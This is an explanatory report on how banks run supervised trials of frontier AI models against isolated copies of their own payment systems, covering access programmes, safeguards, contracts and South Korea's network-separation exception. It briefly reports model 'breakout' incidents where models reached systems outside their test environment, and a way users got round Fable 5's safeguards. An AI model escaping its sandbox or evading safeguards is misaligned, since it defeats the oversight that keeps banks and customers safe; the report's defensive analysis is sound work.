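# Supervised sandbox access for banks testing frontier AI on their own systems: design, safeguards and limits

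## What a supervised trial is and why banks want one

In a supervised trial, a bank gives a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) a copy of some of its own technology and asks the model to break in. The bank might, for example, test a single payment service, the software that accepts a customer's instruction to send money and passes it on to the payment network. The bank's engineers copy the source code, build a working replica on computers cut off from live systems and the internet, and fill it with invented customers. They then tell the model to find a way to move money out of someone else's account, and staff watch while it tries. If the model succeeds, the bank has a flaw to fix before a thief finds it.

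*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the model's part in this work. Staff at the AI company Anthropic were testing the model whose announcement in April 2026 led banks to seek trials of this kind. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, a sealed compartment on a computer, and gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to check. It finished with either nothing or a bug report, a demonstration attack and the steps to reproduce it. To avoid hundreds of reports of the same bug, the testers ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final copy then read each report and judged whether the bug was real and worth pursuing.

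Carlini and colleagues worked mostly on open-source software, which anyone can read, whereas a bank's code is secret and protects customers' money.

### The words people use

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. For example, a payment service has a vulnerability if it checks that a customer has logged in but not that the account it debits belongs to that customer. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case perhaps a short script that logs in as one customer and pays out of another's account. Many vulnerabilities never yield an exploit. Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a very widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

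An agent is a model set up to plan and carry out a series of actions with tools, such as running programs or sending network requests. It works within a harness. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of discussions among large UK financial institutions, defines a harness as the tools, workflows, controls, data and operating environments that surround a model and shape its use. In the payment trial, the harness would include the program that feeds code to the model and the rule that a person must approve certain commands. Firms that had tested frontier models told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, that the value they got depended less on the model than on what they had built around it.

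Model safeguards include training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and filters that block them. They usually work, but some harmful requests still get through. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards can also block legitimate tests by banks, because an honest request to attack one's own payment service looks much like a dishonest one. Providers therefore often reduce the safeguards for approved defenders. As a result, a trial may give a model with fewer restraints than the public version access to some of the bank's most sensitive code.

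"Sandbox" has two meanings that are easily confused. Engineers use it for an isolated test environment, a set of computers cut off from live systems and the internet except for connections that someone has deliberately allowed. Financial regulators may use it for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which the authority lets firms test something under relaxed rules and closer supervision. A bank in a regulatory scheme can still connect its test machines to the internet by mistake, and isolating those machines does not exempt the bank from data-protection law. The Bank of England used the engineering sense when it described firms exploring "sandboxed" environments for frontier models.

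"Supervised" is just as vague, so it is worth asking who supervised a given trial. Up to three parties may do so. The provider, the company that develops the model, decides who may use it and can watch for abuse. The financial supervisor, a public authority such as a central bank, oversees the bank as a whole and can ask what it plans to test and what it found. The bank's own overseers are staff who follow the trial as it runs and can approve or stop individual actions. Only the overseers can stop a bad command within seconds, but they are also the least independent of the bank. A bank that tests a freely downloadable model might have no other supervision.

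### What changed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the partners that would receive the model for defensive work. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Earlier models could already find vulnerabilities but could rarely turn them into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine individual pieces into a complete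 attack. Users also needed less skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for any of this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other companies could develop it too, and they soon did. In July, the governor of the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind (Bailey, 2026).

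Raconteur reported that after the announcement, the Bank of England arranged an urgent meeting with financial institutions and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency. In a joint statement in May 2026, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury wrote that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster, more cheaply and at greater scale. They expected the risk to grow as models advanced, and thought firms that had underinvested in security fundamentals would become increasingly exposed.

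The three authorities added no new rules. They asked firms to act under the existing ones, with boards that understand the threat, spending that reflects the danger of systems that vendors no longer support, and the capacity to sort and fix many more vulnerabilities, including those that third parties find. They suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences but did not tell banks to run a frontier model against their own systems. Bailey's letter in July came closer, including improved "vulnerability identification" among the uses of the latest accessible models that the Bank wanted firms to consider. Bailey noted that many firms were already working on it.

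The comparison with a skilled practitioner quickly became outdated. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute, the UK government's model-testing body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The network's design had passed a security review, and it contained no deliberately planted way in. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly stresses that the safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start.

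Some of the strongest models are now broadly available. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with safeguards, even though it rated the model its first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but that the evaluators saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The risk to a bank therefore depends largely on how much of its technology is fully hardened.

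### Why banks are exposed

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), describes the sector's continued reliance on legacy systems and observes that advanced models can find flaws in code written in languages that few human attackers read. The obscurity of that code used to give such systems a little protection. However, the note also lists AI's weaker performance against bespoke systems as a mitigating factor. An outsider cannot tell which of these points holds for a particular bank's ageing, home-built ledger, and a trial on the actual code is a good way to find out.

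Banks also run much software they did not write. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, described how payment systems and other financial infrastructure depend on long chains of proprietary and open-source software and outside suppliers. When many institutions depend on the same component, one flaw exposes all of them at once. This limits what any single bank can achieve by testing its own systems. Bailey conceded that a firm's search of its own technology "can only go so far".

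Connections between institutions add to the risk. Adrian and colleagues cited the February 2025 outage of TARGET, the euro area's settlement system, and a 2023 technical fault in the Bank of England's equivalent as evidence that operational trouble in one place can spill into core markets. Neither was a cyber attack, but an attacker who could cause several such failures in the same week would pose a much more serious problem.

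### Frontier testing or basic security?

Aldasoro and colleagues made the economic case for testing. A defender must protect every system continuously, while an attacker needs only one viable route in, so a tool that makes routes cheaper to find can favour attackers even if both sides adopt it at the same pace. They put the cost of a full attack at about $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. They recommended that defenders use the same tools on their own systems first. Defenders may not have long to do this. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) cited a July estimate that leading open models trailed the restricted ones by four to seven months, after which similar capabilities would become available without safeguards.

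Sceptics answer that attackers rarely bother with undiscovered flaws when easier ways in are available. In this view, which Crisanto and colleagues also summarised, weak authentication and known, unpatched vulnerabilities remain the leading causes of breaches, and frontier AI mainly saves attackers time on methods they already had.

Both camps can cite the 2026 breach report from Verizon, the US telecoms company. Exploited vulnerabilities began 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and overtook stolen credentials for the first time, which seems to support the frontier camp. But organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities identified by the US cyber security agency, down from 38%, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reported that Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI. Security Point Break (2026) noted that part of the fall in credential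 theft came from a change in how Verizon classified incidents. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) also showed that the breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025, so the figures don't cover attacks with Mythos-class models.

Later evidence shows more AI-assisted attacks, but little sign of exotic ones. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In a speech earlier that month, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that attackers can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, vulnerabilities that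 organisations have tolerated for years (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

On this evidence, banks should spend on basic security first. A bank that leaves three-quarters of its known critical flaws open gains little from finding more. But patching known flaws doesn't help with software the bank wrote itself, where no supplier sends warnings and flaws stay unknown until somebody looks for them. Trials can also change which flaws a bank fixes first. Firms told the FCA that frontier models chain several low-rated flaws into one serious route of attack, which a team fixing the highest-rated flaws first would miss. Some firms start with a small, targeted deployment just to see where their process for fixing flaws gets held up, which seems a sensible use of a first trial.

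Cost is more contentious. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, has likened paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). JPMorganChase was among the first to receive such protection.

### Five risks the design must manage

A careless trial can leave a bank worse off than no trial, because the model may reach systems outside the test. This has happened to AI providers themselves, and *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) treats Anthropic's cases as a warning to the industry. At a bank, a forgotten connection may link the test machines to a payment network or another bank.

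The bank's data may leak. Models find more weaknesses when they have more information about a system, and the Bank of England listed source code, security architecture and details of controls among the useful inputs. Together, these describe how a bank protects itself. Unless the model runs on the bank's own machines, the bank also sends this material to the provider or a cloud company.

The list of flaws is probably the most dangerous document the trial produces, and it may leak. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so the company withheld the details. For some of them it published only a cryptographic fingerprint, so that it could later prove what it had known. A bank's list would be far shorter, but every flaw on it would be in that bank's systems, and some would come with a working exploit.

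Staff may misuse the model, or thieves may get hold of it. The case of the Anthropic engineers who woke up to a finished exploit is encouraging for defenders but uncomfortable for anybody who manages insider risk, because a dishonest employee no longer needs to be a skilled hacker. An outsider who took over the harness would gain the model's abilities and whatever access the bank had given it.

Finally, finding and fixing vulnerabilities may disrupt the services banks are trying to protect. A model tested on a live system could bring it down, which is one reason the Bank of England's participants generally regarded direct deployment in production networks as higher risk. Bailey warned that even without malicious use, a surge of discovered vulnerabilities would push firms and suppliers to patch and check changes much faster, causing more errors and outages. Using an isolated copy protects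 the live payment service from the model, but firms still have to install the patches on the live service.

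## Obtaining access to a restricted model

A bank that wants to run a trial can get a model in four ways. It can apply to Anthropic for one of its restricted Mythos models. It can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, a trusted access programme run by OpenAI. Such programmes give vetted organisations a model, or a less restricted version of it, for defensive work. The bank can also use a public model with the safeguards on, or download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run on their own machines.

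In April 2026 banks mostly wanted Mythos. Many of them waited months for it, and their wait shows how access can go wrong.

### The wait for Mythos

JPMorganChase had access to Mythos Preview from the start as a Project Glasswing partner. On 16 April, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that UK financial institutions would get the model "in the next week", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

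On 29 May, UK banks still had no access to Mythos. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that the matter was "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration". iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration over military use of its models. Bailey did not blame that dispute, and said he could not explain why the process differed between companies.

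On 2 June Anthropic opened Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, but not banking, as examples of the industries being added. Crisanto and colleagues list Japan, India and eight European countries among the new locations, and name two financial members, the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

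A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company kept for approved defenders, but it has more safeguards. Anthropic had changed its position quickly. On 2 June it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities.

The US government was also concerned that users could get round the safeguards and use Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, so it issued an export control directive on 12 June. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all foreign users. Britain asked for an exemption, but Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of one.

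The government then allowed about 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5. They needed permission, which suggests that the shutdown had affected American users too. Baran, writing for Cyber Security News, described a phased return in which defenders in sectors such as financial services regained access to Mythos 5 while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The government lifted the control on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass. For nearly three weeks, banks outside the United States could not use even Anthropic's newest public model.

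In mid-July, after the directive had ended, the large British lenders still had no date for access, and the few institutions in the UK with access were mostly local branches of US banks, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026), in *英国银行无缘顶级AI安全模型Mythos 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟*. Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government adviser on AI in banking, argued that Britain should build its own models rather than depend on American companies indefinitely.

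It is unclear how many large British lenders have gained access since. The position of European, Japanese and Indian banks is even less clear, because a country's place on the June list doesn't show whether its banks have access. Since October, banks have been able to apply for a Mythos model under published conditions instead of waiting for Anthropic to pick them.

### Applying to Anthropic or OpenAI

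Anthropic now runs its vetted access through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. OpenAI has renamed its scheme Daybreak and divided it into Blue and Red. The table lists the terms from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's help page. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, and a red team is a group of professionals who imitate attackers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Models with reduced safeguards |
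|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Confirming and ranking vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | The same |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | High-risk attacks on critical systems, such as interbank transfer infrastructure | The same |
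| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Ranking vulnerabilities, code review, malware analysis, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Also GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

The right tier depends on what the bank wants to learn. If it wants a list of real flaws in its payment service, Defense Access may be enough. If it wants to know whether an attacker could move a customer's money, the model has to build an exploit, which requires the Red Team tier. A test of the systems that move money between banks may need Specialized Access, but running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an applicant for that tier. The bank must also show Anthropic that it has authority to test such systems and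 describe what it cannot do in the Red Team tier.

Anthropic's checks get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, a bank verifies its business, describes its security work and attests that staff log in with more than a password and replace their access keys every seven days. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must name its lead and show evidence of the bank's security programme, such as a current certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report. The team must also prove its skill, which it can do with a professional qualification, published research or a redacted test report. The bank must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Banks have good reason to take these precautions anyway, because they guard against dishonest employees and unintended network connections.

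Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer because demand is high. It has no target for Specialized Access, because it reviews each applicant together with the US government. A bank in London or Mumbai that wants to attack its own interbank systems with Mythos therefore still needs the US government's cooperation. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for current models, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). That version also lists reasons for refusal, including the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access.

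Even approved users face limits. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, so a bank cannot use Claude to test whether its payment service would withstand one. Some legitimate requests will still trigger a filter. The company also requires customers to let it retain data, with some exemptions, and by default its staff review what the automated monitors flag.

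According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations, and later added tiers. OpenAI asks an organisation about its cyber capabilities, its planned work and the account it will use, and considers how far it could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. OpenAI requires stronger verification for Red than for Blue. Customers may use either only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Daybreak does not exempt customers from data retention by default, and those with an exemption must set up a separate safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

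Which safeguards OpenAI reduces depends on the model, so it is easy to make mistakes. A bank with only Blue approval gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but if it switches to the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard safeguards return. Approval also has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for the right users or projects, and on the newer models it must also be switched on for each request. If a bank's engineers miss a setting, they may run the whole trial with the standard safeguards still on, find little and conclude that the payment service is sound. Before the trial, they should check the settings by giving the model a harmless task that the standard safeguards are known to block.

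Anthropic and OpenAI can both end access quickly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform also loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. OpenAI's contract terms are broader, allowing it to take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business, including suspension without a refund.

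### Doing without approval

Anthropic has also put Mythos 5 inside a product, Claude Security, which gives customers scan results but does not let them instruct the model. A bank on an Enterprise plan selects a code repository, and the product returns each suspected flaw with its type, a confidence rating, a severity rating and a proposed fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can steer the model, whereas someone who receives only a patch has much less to misuse. Claude Security is a good option for a bank with no red team. However, it cannot show whether an attacker could combine several small flaws to commit a theft, because the bank cannot ask the model to try.

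A bank can experiment more freely with a public model than with a restricted one. Anyone with an ordinary account can ask Anthropic's public models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, and OpenAI's standard access covers code review and patching. However, the filters on public models may block attempts to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5, at its launch, passed blocked cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A bank using a model that does this should record which model answered, or it may judge the wrong one.

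Use of a publicly available model is not necessarily private. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for prompts and answers from Fable and Mythos models, and automated systems check them for harmful content. Public access is also not secure, as foreign users of Fable 5 found in June.

With an open-weight model, no outsider vets the bank, limits its uses or watches what it does. The bank can remove whatever safeguards the model has and keep its code on its premises, and no company or government can switch off a copy already running there. But the bank must supply the computers and expertise and do all the supervision itself. It also gets a weaker model, about four to seven months behind the leading models according to the AI Security Institute's July estimate.

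Counting from April, that estimate implies an open model as capable as Mythos Preview some time between August and early November. It is only an estimate, and an average lag is a poor guide to how well a given model would handle one bank's home-built ledger. Still, a bank that wanted Mythos Preview in the spring and never got it should now test the best open models before assuming that it needs a restricted one. The restricted models have improved too, so a bank that wants to know what the best-equipped attacker could do will learn more from testing them.

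### Who should get the strongest models first?

Anthropic restricted Mythos because a model that can help a bank find flaws in its systems can also help a thief find them. The company wanted defenders to have some time with the model before attackers had anything similar. In June it expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards. The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports Anthropic's caution. Within days of that model's release, the US government had it withdrawn because of concerns about a way around its safeguards.

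Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking with Mythos were overstated, and Crisanto and colleagues record accusations that Anthropic was amplifying fear to draw attention to its products. In most of their complaints, however, banks accepted that the model was powerful and wanted it for that reason.

Their main objection is that selective access protects some banks and leaves their rivals exposed. Axios observed that advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also comes from access to models, which AI companies help control. Banks with access may suffer too. Bailey warned that a country could not consider itself safe after dealing only with its own banks, because banks are too closely connected. A US bank that has fixed its own flaws can still lose money if a British bank on the other side of a payment has not.

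Foreign banks also depend on decisions in Washington. Crisanto and colleagues call this "sovereign access risk". The June directive showed that this risk can materialise through no fault of the bank. Rees's proposed solution, a domestic model, would take years and a great deal of money to build, so it would not help a bank planning a trial this winter.

Small banks had little chance under the original scheme. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the June entrants, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, a threshold nearly every local lender would miss. The October tiers are fairer, since any properly run bank should be able to meet the conditions for Defense Access. Red Team Access remains difficult for a bank that has no red team. It can hire a testing firm, but the firm needs its own approval and a second approval to work for clients. The firm's staff must operate the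 model themselves and give the bank only finished reports.

Restricting direct access was reasonable in April, but how the head start was shared out is harder to defend. A British lender that still had no date for access on 14 July had lost 14 weeks of a head start that lasts only about 17 to 30 weeks, if open models trail by four to seven months. Anthropic had chosen organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, and the large British banks had a strong claim on that measure. Although Bailey's account suggests that the US administration was the obstacle rather than Anthropic, the delay left the lenders just as exposed.

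### What access costs

By December, banks with access were complaining about the cost. At an event in November, soon after a major outage at JPMorganChase's consumer business, Jamie Dimon objected to having to buy frontier AI to repair weaknesses that frontier AI had exposed. Executives at two other large banks shared his resentment, according to *Jamie Dimon Says It's Like "Buying A Fire Extinguisher From The Arsonists"* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

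The $25 billion in that article's headline is Boston Consulting Group's estimate of what the whole banking industry would pay for a rushed move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, not the price of the models. It estimates that an orderly move would cost about $12 billion. A bank pays far less for access. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an earlier version of the verification programme as free, and the company bills Mythos 5 scans in Claude Security as ordinary use. The bank also pays for people to check the results and fix the flaws.

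Those later costs seem to cause much of the anger. *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, says an executive at a large US bank expected updating its systems to cost more than the savings the bank had promised from AI. Another bank's chief executive had moved to cheaper models for almost everything except defending against the weaknesses that frontier companies had exposed. That bank has little bargaining power when it buys frontier models for defence, where it needs them most.

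Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had taken steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", including delaying the release of Mythos to allow more work on defences. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic created the danger, but it doesn't address the price of protection against it. Banks will probably get a better price when open models are good enough for more of the work.

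### What to settle in the contract

A bank should expect to accept most of the provider's standard terms, but it should ask for changes to any that could ruin a trial. It should first make sure it has permission for the tests. The contract should name the accounts, users and systems under test, and the bank should hold written consent from the owner of anything it doesn't own, since even a single payment service may contain a supplier's software or run on a cloud company's machines. If outside testers will take part, the bank must settle whose approval they work under. OpenAI forbids customers to share their credentials with third parties without its written consent, and Anthropic tells outside testing firms to apply for themselves.

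A lawyer should review the liability terms. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties when anyone uses the customer's approved credentials in breach of the programme's rules, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. As written, this could include misuse by someone who steals the credentials, and perhaps cases where a model gets from the test machines into another company's network. A negotiated enterprise agreement won't necessarily help, because the clause overrides the main contract. The bank would need to get the clause itself changed, or check that its insurance covers the risk.

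The bank should ask the provider for advance notice of any suspension, a reason for it, a named person to appeal to and a refund for unused service. It may not get these terms, since both providers reserve wide discretion and OpenAI states that a purchase cannot guarantee access to Daybreak. The bank should plan for access to stop in the middle of a test. Engineers can save the model's findings and the record of its actions to the bank's own storage as the trial runs, so that they lose only the remaining work if the provider suspends access.

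Smaller changes can also interrupt a trial. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves, for Defense Access, so any harness that relies on them will stop working. OpenAI will remove a preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer service on 1 February 2027. The bank should ask for the same model version and safeguards throughout the trial, and for warning of any change, because results from before and after a switch aren't comparable. The contract must also settle what the provider keeps and for how long, because this affects what the bank can safely show the model.

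Finally, the bank needs a second model in reserve. Contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI protect it if one company suspends its account or has an outage, but a US export directive could cover both. A bank outside the United States is safer with an open-weight model running on its own machines as the reserve, even if that model finds fewer flaws. The engineers should build the harness to run either model, and try both on the same small piece of code before the trial begins. If the reserve is another restricted model, the bank should apply for both at the same time.

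## Agreeing the trial with the financial supervisor

In most countries, a bank does not need its supervisor's permission to run a frontier model against an isolated copy of its own software. As usual, it must still keep important services running, control its suppliers, protect customers' data and report serious incidents. In South Korea, however, a security rule keeps banks' internal networks apart from the internet, so a bank needs an exception to use a hosted model on its internal systems.

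Even where the law allows a trial, a supervisor can offer things that the provider cannot. The supervisor can suspend a rule that obstructs the trial and set conditions in return. It can require banks to report what they learn, so that banks outside the trial benefit too. It can also promise not to punish an honest mistake, such as a hurried security patch that takes a payment service down for ten minutes. But it cannot authorise an attack on a supplier's systems, and its promise of leniency does not normally bind the data-protection authority or a customer who sues.

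### South Korea's separation rule

In 2013 a cyberattack paralysed the computers of several South Korean banks and broadcasters. The government responded by requiring financial firms to separate their internal networks from the internet (Park 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*). This stops an intruder who takes over an employee's web browser from reaching the bank's ledger directly, but it also stops the bank's engineers from sending the ledger's source code directly to a model in a provider's data centre.

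The government had already made exceptions for some cloud software. Firms needed approval through a regulatory sandbox to use it, but in January the Financial Services Commission (2026), which sets financial policy, proposed dropping that step for administrative and back-office programs. The proposal did not cover AI for security.

The commission announced a separate, temporary exception in May, after Mythos arrived. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Authorities Permit Use of AI and SaaS for Security Purposes* gives the original terms. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that a supplier runs and customers use over the internet. A firm could apply if it had at least 10 trillion won in assets (about $7 billion), at least 1,000 permanent staff and a dedicated chief information security officer. Forty-nine firms qualified. The commission planned to admit up to 10 in a first round, another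 10 to 20 by September, and the remaining applicants in the last quarter of the year.

Experts assessed each applicant's security and its skill with AI. The ten firms admitted in June were the banks Shinhan, Hana, Woori and KakaoBank, three securities firms, two insurers and a card company (김, 2026, *보안목적 AI '망분리 의무' 적용 안한다…금융사 10곳에 비조치의견서 발급*). Each received a no-action letter, in which the authorities promise not to penalise a firm for breaking a particular rule. The letters last one year and cover only the separation rule, which stays in force for everyone else.

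### What firms must do in return

The first ten firms may use only services that hold a recognised cloud-security certificate, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27017. They must also monitor and control any external transfer of personal credit data or identity numbers. The certificate is useful evidence that the supplier runs its cloud carefully, but it provides little information about what an agent will do once connected to a bank's systems.

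Firms must manage that risk themselves. The Financial Services Commission's *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026) requires them to draw up internal controls to replace network separation. A firm unsure what to include could start with the measures Crisanto and colleagues recommend for autonomous AI in general: an inventory of the agents in use, logs of their activity, limits on the tools and data they can access, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop them.

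Firms also have to report their findings to the government. The commission wants to know what is distinctive about AI security risks, how attackers might use frontier models and which defences would help, and it plans to use the answers to revise its guidelines. This level of detail is sensible because the commission can learn from a type of flaw without holding a list of the unfixed flaws at ten large firms.

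Few results are public so far. *Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (Financial News, 2026) describes an interim review from September, which found that the models had analysed codebases of several million to tens of millions of lines within hours and worked about equally well for experienced and inexperienced users. According to the review, the flaws they found were unlikely to lead to immediate security incidents because firms had other layers of defence. The review did not report how many flaws the models found, how many reports were false alarms or how much the work cost, so another bank cannot use it to judge whether a trial is worthwhile. The commission has promised to share more across the sector when the first test ends, including the types of flaw found and practical advice on AI-based inspection.

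### Penalty relief for outages

Security officers have good reason to delay a patch if every outage risks a penalty. The commission's May plan was therefore to reduce or waive penalties for minor, unavoidable system failures during preventive patching, provided that the firm restored service promptly and protected consumers.

MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on responding to AI-related financial cyber threats* (2026) reports that the commission's Immunity Review Committee approved the relief on 2 July. The approved relief covers outages during both AI security testing and patching. The two conditions come from the May plan, so a firm should check them against the July decision before relying on them.

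Suppose a bank patches its payment service on a Sunday night and the service fails. The bank would have a strong case for relief under those conditions if it had a way to reverse the patch, used it to restore service in 20 minutes and compensated any customer who paid a late fee. Its case would be weak if it had no way to reverse the patch and stayed offline until Monday afternoon. Either way, it could not expect the relief to cover leaked customer data, because the decision concerns outages.

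This is probably the easiest part of the Korean scheme for other supervisors to copy. It costs little and addresses the worry that faster patching will cause more failures. The main danger is that firms will use it to excuse careless work, so the conditions matter.

### The second round and the autumn breaches

In September the commission lowered the thresholds to 2 trillion won in assets and 300 permanent staff. It also admitted electronic payment companies for the first time, under separate criteria. The number of eligible firms rose from 49 to 75, but the commission would choose no more than 15. *금융권 망분리 테스트 신청 문턱 낮췄지만 또 '대형사 우위'* (임, 2026) reports that an official at the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects firms, conceded that large firms might still have an advantage because they had used AI more.

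Hackers then attacked financial companies, 37 of which reported 40 incidents between 30 September and 3 November, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting on Strengthening Cyber Defense Framework* (2026). Park adds that the incidents exposed more than 473,000 records and that thieves took at least 1 billion won, roughly $700,000. Two of the victims, Shinhan and Hana, were already in the AI programme. 박 and 조 (2026) report in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절* that Shinhan lost the data of about 25,000 customers and Hana lost the data of 89.

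The breaches do not show that the exception made banks less safe. A senior official told 박 and 조 that the breaches had little direct connection with the separation rule. 이 (2026), in *'빗장 풀려다 해킹 폭탄'···금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나*, explains that the attackers mostly got in through outward-facing systems for loans and staff support, not core networks. Some people in the industry concluded that separation had protected the most important data. Still, taking part in the programme does not guarantee safety, since a bank can spend months testing its ledger with the best available model and still lose customer data through a website for loan brokers.

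The commission postponed the second round on 6 October, the day before it was due to announce the winners. A month later, *'망분리 예외' 국민은행 탈락...농협·기업은행 선정* (서, 2026) reported that the commission had chosen 13 firms and notified them. Park wrote on the same day that selection had not yet begun, but I find 서's account more convincing because it names most of the firms, including NH Nonghyup Bank, the Industrial Bank of Korea and Kakao Pay.

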